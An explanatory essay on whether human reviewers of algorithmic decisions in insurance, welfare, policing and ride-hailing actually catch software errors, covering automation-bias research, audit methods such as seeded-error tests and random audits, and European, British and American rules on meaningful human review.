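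In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls from before and after the software arrived. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher and around 30% otherwise. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' concern was usually justified.

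The workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The software marked the cases it rated highest-risk for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. Among cases scored below the mandatory level, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparable pattern for overestimates.

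The workers may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong, and may have just heard something alarming on the phone and acted on it. The result for the child is the same either way, and it depends on what information the workers had besides the score. The table compares the workers with Cigna's medical directors, based on former Cigna doctors' descriptions of the job.

| | Allegheny County's call workers | Cigna's medical directors |
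|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to look through the records, though the study gives no minutes per call | 1.2 seconds per claim on average, which Cigna disputes |
| Information | The call itself, and a database with the correct values | Billing codes and the coverage policy |
| Competence | Had learned to decide before the software existed | Qualified doctors |
| Authority | Free to decide most cases; needed approval to drop the highest-risk ones | Formally free to refuse a denial |

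Information probably made the biggest difference. The fault corrupted the data that went into the score but not the database, so workers could still see a family's real history. The software also gave them only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault but might equally have discouraged workers from opening the records. Reyes's reviewer gets a convenient list of this kind.

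This study covers past decisions in one county, so it can't establish which of the four conditions mattered most. But unlike the laboratory experiments, it covers decisions that professionals made about real children.

### Person and software against software alone

A reviewer can catch some errors and still make the decisions worse overall, by overriding the software when it is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

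The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made performance worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment found both patterns with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

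*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found neither an overall loss nor a gain in experiments from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger update restricted to generative AI, which used AI agents to find and code the studies and drew on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

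An insurer could fairly cite these averages against having a nurse check every decision by software that is more accurate than she is. They are less relevant to a nurse who can open a file that the software has misread, because she can judge that case better than the software can. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then made the final one. The 2026 update found better results where they divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as exploratory. A reviewer who checks the source documents for facts the software could have missed may therefore add more than one who judges the whole case again from the same summary.

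### When detection collapses

The conditions that weaken review tend to occur together, but the evidence for some is much better than for others. The table grades the evidence for each condition separately, strongest first.

| Condition | Effect on detection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can't see the underlying file, or has no time to open it | Close to zero for errors that only the file reveals | Very strong: follows from the task itself, and fits the reversals in Michigan's staff-assisted cases |
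| The software overlooks the problem or recommends the wrong answer | Often falls by a third or more | Strong: repeated experiments, some with professionals; weaker in experts doing their usual work |
| Errors are rare | Fell by about a quarter in the best-known experiment | Strong for visual searches; indirect for written files |
| The reviewer has little experience | Wrong advice does more damage | Moderate: two small studies of radiology agree |
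| The reviewer can open the file but has to hurry | Larger mistakes, but no more frequent in the one experiment | Weak: few data, and field reports without caseload figures |
| The reviewer has used the software for a long time | May fall in unassisted work while use continues | Weak: one observational study found a decline, and a later trial found no lasting one |

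## How to tell real review from rubber-stamping

Experiments show what makes reviewers miss errors, but someone still has to measure whether an insurer's own nurses are reading the files. The cheapest measures use records the pipeline already keeps, such as time stamps, overrides and appeals, but none of these directly shows what share of errors reviewers catch.

### Seconds per case

If Dana Reyes's fax runs to 500 words, it takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A reviewer who closes the case in 20 seconds, let alone the 1.2 seconds reported for Cigna's doctors, can't have read it, however skilled she is.

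Times above that floor prove little, because a reviewer who takes five minutes on a case may have spent them reading the software's summary or her email. Average times prove even less. If she closes 90 files in 10 seconds each and spends 20 minutes on each of another ten, her average is 129 seconds, which clears the two-minute floor even though she read only ten of the 100 files. An auditor therefore needs the time for every case, and preferably a log of whether the reviewer opened the fax. Batch approval can make careful review look like rubber-stamping, because a doctor who studies 50 files and then approves them all with one click may appear to have decided them in the same second.

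According to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, there is no ideal review time per case. The regulator suggests running through the process several times with reviewers, using synthetic files if necessary, to see how long they typically take. An insurer could use this method to set a minimum review time before it sets a caseload. It shouldn't then make that minimum a target, because reviewers can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

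### Override rates in Poland, Catalonia and Spain

The Dutch authority calls the override rate a simple measure and a starting point for further investigation. Published rates tend to be low, but the reasons differ.

Clerks at Polish job centres overrode the algorithm that profiled the unemployed in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They rarely did so because they were overworked and could get into trouble for it, not because they trusted the algorithm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

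The Polish figure may also miss some disagreement. Clerks had to match a job seeker's answer about the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option, and the log would then have recorded agreement with the computer. The single national rate also averages over differences between offices. In many areas the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it.

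Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending, which informs decisions about parole and temporary leave. About 100 staff, called validators, check its risk levels. Jordi Camps, an official at the Catalan justice department, said the validators reached the same result as the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. That implies an override rate of 5% or less, though the figure is an official's estimate rather than a published statistic.

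A low rate of disagreement can mean that the software is good. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the Catalan tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts. But equal accuracy wouldn't produce 95% agreement. If a reviewer and a program are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently, they agree in only 68% (both right in 64%, both wrong in 4%). If they agree in 95%, either they make mostly the same mistakes or one is following the other. Both are plausible in Catalonia, where prison staff supply the information the algorithm uses. Castillo Ocaranza also finds the tool more lenient than experts, which should produce some disagreement if validators are judging for themselves.

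With a risk score, nobody can go through the individual cases afterwards and count the errors a validator should have caught. Of the inmates RisCanvi rated medium or high risk, 82% did not reoffend, according to an analysis of official data from 2014. The same data imply that about 18% did, compared with about 5% of those rated low risk, so the higher rating could be fair even for people who never commit another crime. In Reyes's case, by contrast, a reviewer can check whether the fax records physiotherapy.

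Looking at overrides where the software is known to be weak would be more useful. An audit by the firm Dribia, using data from 2015 to 2020, found that RisCanvi failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). Validators exercising their own judgment should have raised the rating for many of these inmates. If they overrode the algorithm no more often in this group than elsewhere, they were probably following it.

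Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. Officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to an outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* gives the same figure but attributes it to a 2014 study, so the figure is old. The government refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). It later announced a major overhaul of the programme, in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

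Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues point out that in the version of VioGén used until 2024, officers could raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. The override rate therefore counts only the cases in which an officer thought the score was too low, and omits those in which an officer thought it was too high. Yet scores that are too high seem to be much more common. Martínez Garay (2025) reports in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that VioGén identifies low-risk cases well, but that no further attack follows many of its high-risk ratings. Police protection probably prevented an attack in some of those cases, and the system is designed to accept false alarms rather than leave women unprotected.

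### What an override rate can prove

If somebody knows how often the software is wrong, the override rate puts a ceiling on the detection rate. Suppose 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1%. Even if every override corrects a mistake, they catch only 10 of the 50 errors, or a fifth. If half the overrides are themselves mistaken, they catch a tenth. With p again standing for the software's error rate,

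detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ p

The same inequality can test an organisation's claims. If an insurer says its reviewers catch 80% of errors, and it records a 1% override rate, it implies that its software is wrong at most 1.25% of the time, which an auditor can check. A high override rate proves less, because reviewers may be overriding correct outputs. If they override 8% of outputs and 5% of outputs are wrong, the ceiling on their catch rate is above 100%, so the inequality doesn't limit how many errors they could be catching.

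Often nobody outside the organisation knows p. The EDPS proposes that if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the system should be presumed to operate on its own. The organisation would then have to show that its oversight works.

### What appeals leave out

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth base their 90% error rate for nH Predict on denials that patients appealed. Suppose patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and win 90% of those appeals. If the appeals reach the right result, 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right. The other 99,800 were never appealed, so the total number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980, or 0.18% to 99.98% of all denials. A wrongful denial also doesn't necessarily mean that nH Predict made a wrong prediction, since UnitedHealth says a doctor makes each denial.

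More appeals raise the bottom of this range but hardly lower the top. In the inspector general's figures for skilled nursing admissions, 18% of denials were appealed and 95% of those were reversed, so insurers would reverse at least 17% of all denials on appeal. That figure is troubling, and it requires no assumption about the people who didn't appeal. For all Medicare Advantage prior authorization in 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed and 80.7% of those were wholly or partly reversed, so the range is 9% to 98%.

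The newest figures are for 2025, the first year for which federal rules made insurers in several markets post such data on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers.

| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Does an outside reviewer automatically see denials the insurer upholds? |
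|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| Federal marketplace plans | 18% | 43% | No |

These reversal rates partly measure how good the appeal process is, so they aren't error rates and don't show that Medicare Advantage insurers make the worst decisions. An insurer could lower its rate by rejecting more appeals. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that insurers review their own denials more carefully when an outsider will see the ones they uphold. Among the Medicare Advantage insurers, the rate ran from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene.

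The fall from 80.7% to 67% also doesn't show that insurers' first decisions improved. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests at six large insurers, weighted by enrolment. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so readers can't use the new data to set even a lower limit on wrongful denials. An insurer that reports a 0% reversal rate may have upheld every denial or received no appeals.

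People who were wrongly denied probably appeal more readily than others, so the reversal rate probably overstates the error rate. However, the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal. KFF adds that some denials may be reversed because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the original request, in which case the first reviewer may have been right based on the file she had.

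### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded-error test directly measures how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes. The insurer takes closed cases on which several experts agree and introduces a realistic error into the software's output, for instance by deleting the physiotherapy from the summary while leaving it in the fax. It adds these cases to the ordinary queue unmarked, keeps the usual pace, and records how many the reviewers correct. Someone has to intercept the decisions before they reach a real patient. The insurer should also include unaltered cases with known answers, to count how often reviewers override the software when it is right.

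If reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. That is precise enough to refute a claim that they catch most errors. If they catch 4 of 20, the estimate is the same but the interval widens to 8% to 42%. Testing one person takes a long time. A nurse who reads 40 files a day, 2% of which contain a planted error, needs 125 working days to see 100 of them.

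Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the display then shows whether the software inserted it. This gives supervisors a hit rate for each screener and gives screeners regular practice spotting objects they might otherwise never see.

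The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends something similar for decisions about people, which it calls "mystery shopping". The organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers object. The authority warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm openly, depending on how managers do it.

Planted errors work best for matters of fact, such as a misread fax, because doctors can disagree about whether a patient needs a scan. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Planting errors can also raise the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people miss more when targets are rare. If the software is wrong in 0.5% of files and the insurer plants errors in another 2%, reviewers meet five times as many errors as they otherwise would. Detection may drop once the test ends, which is a reason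 to run it permanently.

### Deciding without the software

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the case without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. The Dutch authority suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm, which serves the same purpose.

Suppose an insurer has 500 files reviewed, at $20 each, by people who can't see the software's proposal, and they disagree with the software on 60 of them, or 12%. Ordinary reviewers, who see the proposal, override only 1%. Seeing the proposal evidently changes people's answers, but it may change them for the better. A panel of experts therefore examines the 60 disputed files and finds that the software was wrong in 25, which is 5% of the 500. This 5% is the missing p. Since the ordinary reviewers override only 1% of files, their detection rate can be no more than about a fifth.

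Blind reviewers and software can make the same mistakes, especially if both work from the same incomplete file. The panel never sees those cases, so the true error rate may be above 5% and the detection rate lower still. It also helps to have two people decide some of the same files blind. If they also disagree on 12%, reviewers disagree with the software no more often than with a colleague.

### Auditing cases that nobody appealed

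Auditing a random sample of closed cases avoids the selection problem in appeals, because the choice of files doesn't depend on which patients complained. If an auditor examines 400 of the 100,000 denials and finds 40 wrong, the error rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 13%. That puts the number of wrongful denials between roughly 7,000 and 13,000, whereas the appeals alone could only place it between 180 and 99,980. At $20 a file, the audit costs $8,000.

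The US health department's inspector general did such an audit for a report published in 2022. Its reviewers examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, a rate that affects many people when insurers issue millions of denials. In the same year, according to KFF, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. Using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

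The two figures are also hard to reconcile. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. If every reversal corrected a denial of the kind the inspector general counted as wrong, people must have appealed almost half of the wrongful denials and under 2% of the rest. It seems more likely that insurers reversed many denials after receiving missing paperwork than that people were this good at identifying wrongful ones.

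A federal programme in the United States requires each state's unemployment agency to routinely draw random samples of both paid and denied claims and have investigators review them again.

Random audits find few errors when errors are rare. If 0.5% of denials are wrong, a sample of 400 will contain two wrong ones on average. An audit of final decisions also measures the software and the reviewers together. To separate them, the auditor has to check the software's proposals too. If 5% of the proposals were wrong and 4% of the final decisions are wrong, the reviewers reduced errors by a net one fifth.

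| Measure | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | Opening and closing times for every case; a log of documents opened | Shows that nobody read the file, but never that somebody did |
| Override rate | The software's proposal and the final decision | Means little without the software's error rate |
| Reversal rate on appeal | Numbers of denials, appeals and reversals | Covers only people who appeal, and depends on how good the appeal is |
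| Seeded-error test | Cases with agreed answers; a way to insert and intercept them | Tests only the errors that someone thought to plant |
| Blind second review | Independent decisions on the same files; experts to settle disputes | Misses errors that people and software share |
| Random audit | A random sample of closed cases with their full files | Needs large samples when errors are rare |

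## What the law counts as human review

An insurer can measure what share of errors its nurses catch by planting known errors in the cases they review, but almost no laws require this test. The main European and American rules on automated decisions require a person to take part, and some specify what the reviewer must read, what qualifications the reviewer needs and whether the reviewer can change the result. None sets a minimum detection rate or a minimum time per case.

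### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

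An organisation could try to escape the rule by adding an employee who clicks "confirm", since the decision would no longer rest solely on software. European regulators anticipated this in their guidance, which requires oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance sets no minimum review time, so an employer could appear to comply while assigning a qualified reviewer 400 files a day, with full access to each.

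### When a score is the decision

Another way around Article 22 is to split the decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank turned down an applicant known in court as OQ, SCHUFA said that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit-scoring agency itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Nobody disputed that software produced the score or that Article 22 of the GDPR covers loan refusals, as the legal affairs site Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, so the court had to decide whether a score could be a decision. The judges reasoned that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to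 the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, and that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

This makes the override rate useful as legal evidence. A bank whose staff override the score in one case in a hundred, as Polish job-centre clerks did with their profiling tool, is probably drawing strongly on it, while a bank whose staff override it in one case in five may not be. But the court set no threshold, and the test doesn't depend on whether the overrides were correct.

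### Uber's risk team

Four drivers tested the "token gesture" standard after Uber closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialist team then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, closing an account required two employees to agree, and based on that explanation an Amsterdam district court found that there had been meaningful human intervention.

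In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The other driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

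The appeal court was right to want more than a description of the procedure, but whether an interview took place is only a rough indication of whether anyone examined the evidence. An employee could talk to a driver for ten minutes and then accept the software's proposal, or find the software's mistake in the trip records without calling anyone.

According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*, the court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers had asked about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and how it allocated rides. Across the two companies, the court treated several such scores and allocations as automated decisions, eight months before the EU court did the same for credit scores.

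The largest penalty under Article 22 came in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million for unlawful automated decision-making after complaints from 171 French drivers. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts whose ratings stayed low. The fine is the second-largest in GDPR history, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026).

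The decision against Uber rests on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator's summary, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so it didn't have to settle how much review is enough. Uber has appealed. It denies ever having automated permanent closures, according to a Reuters report excerpted by BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation.

### The AI Act and Britain's new rule

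Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret an output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for review, but the Act doesn't specify this.

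The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide on public benefits, score people's credit, manage workers or price health insurance. It doesn't cover content moderation or private insurers' decisions on individual claims. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Cigna's PxDx would therefore probably not count as AI under the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies however simple the software is.

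Organisations don't yet have to comply with either article. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply to the uses listed above from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

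Britain has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, provided they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

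That moves the human check from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who ask for it. If 10% of the people wrongly refused ask for a human, and the human corrects 80% of those errors, 8% of all wrongful refusals are corrected. The same reviewer would correct 80% by reading every file before the decision, but that would cost much more.

The Act doesn't say whether human review of an HMRC decision to suspend Child Benefit would count as "meaningful" if the member of staff who suspended it never looked at the payroll record.

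### American rules for denying care

American health insurance rules specify more precisely what the reviewer must read. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, alongside Medicare's coverage criteria. A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end her care based on that prediction alone.

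An insurer that ended care only to meet a target like naviHealth's reported 1% goal would break this rule. But a doctor can usually find another reason in a long file, so the word "alone" leaves much the same loophole as "solely" does in Europe.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by saying its system isn't AI. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part, and Arizona passed one that requires a medical director to review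 each denial individually and exercise independent judgment.

If Dana Reyes lived in California and her reviewer denied the scan after reading only the software's summary, the reviewer would probably have broken SB 1120. Nobody outside the insurer would know unless the insurer logged which documents the reviewer opened, and the statute doesn't require that. The law might not protect Reyes anyway, because states generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves.

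The time limits in these rules apply to the whole decision. Many insurers now have 72 hours for an urgent request and seven days for a standard one (Kuzma, 2026, *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*). Patients benefit from quick answers, but an insurer short of reviewers can meet a deadline by having each of them read less.

The state laws also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress was still considering AI legislation as of KFF's May 2026 review. A state could make its rule harder to challenge by imposing the duty on doctors, as Arizona does, since states have long regulated both medicine and insurance.

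### WISeR: paying the reviewer from the savings

Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorization before 2026. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1% of spending on Part B, which covers outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On 1 January 2026, CMS began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private technology companies, which may use AI, now review requests for procedures such as spinal steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

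Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that contractors must have a clinician review each denial, and that they forfeit their fee for any denial a patient overturns on appeal. For other denials, they earn a percentage of the savings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that CMS calculates this payment from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". Medicare instead reimburses its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of their reviews.

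Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the contractor's share is 10%. The contractor earns $100 for any denial, even a wrongful one, unless the patient appeals and wins. It then earns what it would have earned by approving the procedure. At Medicare Advantage appeal rates, it would keep an average of $91 per wrongful denial. The hypothetical nurse, who spends 12 minutes on each file and corrects one in 25, would therefore cost the contractor $20 in wages and almost $4 in lost fees per file. CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with poor quality scores, which could change this result if the scores depended heavily on wrongful denials.

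Most of what outsiders know about the reviews comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that released about 1,000 pages of government records in September 2026. Writing for the EFF, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026) reports in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* that the lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials doesn't show how many were wrong.

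CMS pressed four of the six contractors in the first three months, according to letters released in October. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer missed the extended deadline for its portal in Ohio. Virtix Health, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. Genzeon and Zyter said they had largely fixed their problems, and Zyter said its faults hadn't affected clinical review. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. They mostly concern lateness and paperwork, which CMS could see without knowing how carefully a clinician had read a file.

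In the first six months of the WISeR pilot, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services didn't change significantly. The study was published in JAMA in October 2026 and summarised by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The comparison is good evidence that WISeR caused the fall, and experts consider the targeted services low-value for most patients.

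But the figures combine patients who avoided a useless injection with patients who needed one and gave up or were still waiting. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Total spending won't show whether the pilot works either. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* explains that skin substitutes for wounds, one of the targeted products, account for most of the spending, and that CMS expected a separate price change to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026.

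### The missing requirement

The table compares the standards by what a reviewer needs in order to catch errors.

| Standard | Time | Information | Competence | Authority | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the regulators' guidance | No minimum | All relevant data | Required | Required | Regulators and courts, usually after complaints |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum; "support" required | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs | Required, with training | Power to override and stop | Regulators, from December 2027 for the listed uses |
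| UK Act of 2025 | No minimum | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied | Implied | Regulator and courts |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Deadline for the decision only | Patient's history, notes, doctor's recommendations | Relevant expertise | Implied | Federal audits and appeals |
| California's SB 1120 | Deadline for the decision only | Much the same as Medicare Advantage | Licensed and competent | Only this person may deny | State regulators |
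| WISeR | Deadline for the decision only | Medicare's coverage rules applied to the request | A clinician | Must review every denial | Deadlines, quality scores and appeals |

Because the requirements don't cover how long a reviewer spends on each case, employers can meet all of them and still give reviewers too many files to read. Regulators could easily measure this time, because most systems record when a reviewer opens and closes a case. They could demand those time stamps even without setting a minimum review time.

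### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Better-drafted rules won't help much if people can't do what the rules require. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the policies make matters worse.

1. Policymakers accept risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
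3. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore gives little protection.
5. It still makes the algorithm look safe, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for its failures to the overseer.
6. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed systems that governments ought to fix or reject.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and the experiments support a weaker version of it. Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, but Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners often resisted faulty scores. People can catch a system's errors under some conditions, but the rules mostly don't ensure those conditions.

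The fifth premise fits some cases better than others. When critics said a computer had made the decisions, Cigna pointed to its medical directors, and HMRC pointed to the staff who made each suspension. But Robodebt and MiDAS did enormous damage without any promise that a person would check each debt or accusation. Governments evidently adopt bad systems even without oversight rules, so abolishing those rules wouldn't stop them.

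Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. A seeded-error test would be a natural way to provide that evidence. The public and its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This safeguard could fail if officials are not candid, as when Australian officials sought Cabinet approval for Robodebt with a proposal that left out income averaging. Public review would have given welfare lawyers a chance to ask how the department calculated the debts.

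### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an overseer who takes the blame for a system she barely controls a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the overseer absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it. Green gives the example of Robert Williams, an innocent man whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy work by investigators, and the investigation was poor, but it started from a poor match by the software.

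In the clearest later case, also involving Uber, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been watching her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Among insurers and benefits agencies, blame has mostly fallen on organisations or officials above the individual reviewer. Patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rather than individual doctors, and the corruption findings over Robodebt concerned two officials who had misled colleagues or the ombudsman. Ordinary reviewers have been more useful to these organisations as proof that a human made the decision than as people to punish. That could change if regulators began fining reviewers personally, which would be unfair to a nurse whose employer gives her 72 seconds per file.

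### Does a duty to review still help?

These rules can be defended even if reviewers miss a lot. A duty to review also obliges an organisation to keep evidence of review, exposes it to liability if no review took place, and gives the person affected an argument in court that doesn't require proving the software was wrong.

Three Uber drivers won under Article 22 of the GDPR because the company couldn't show what its investigators had done. Courts have let claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth continue because the insurers had promised that doctors or clinical staff would make the decisions. In Australia, the ombudsman could call hundreds of payment cancellations unlawful because parliament had given officials a discretion that nobody exercised. Uber has also stopped the automated decisions for which the Dutch regulator fined it.

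Going to court is slow, however, and a victory can be hard to enforce. French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. After the Amsterdam ruling, Uber failed to give two drivers the information the court had ordered, and by October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). Those drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, but someone like Reyes, with a single refused scan, would probably not sue.

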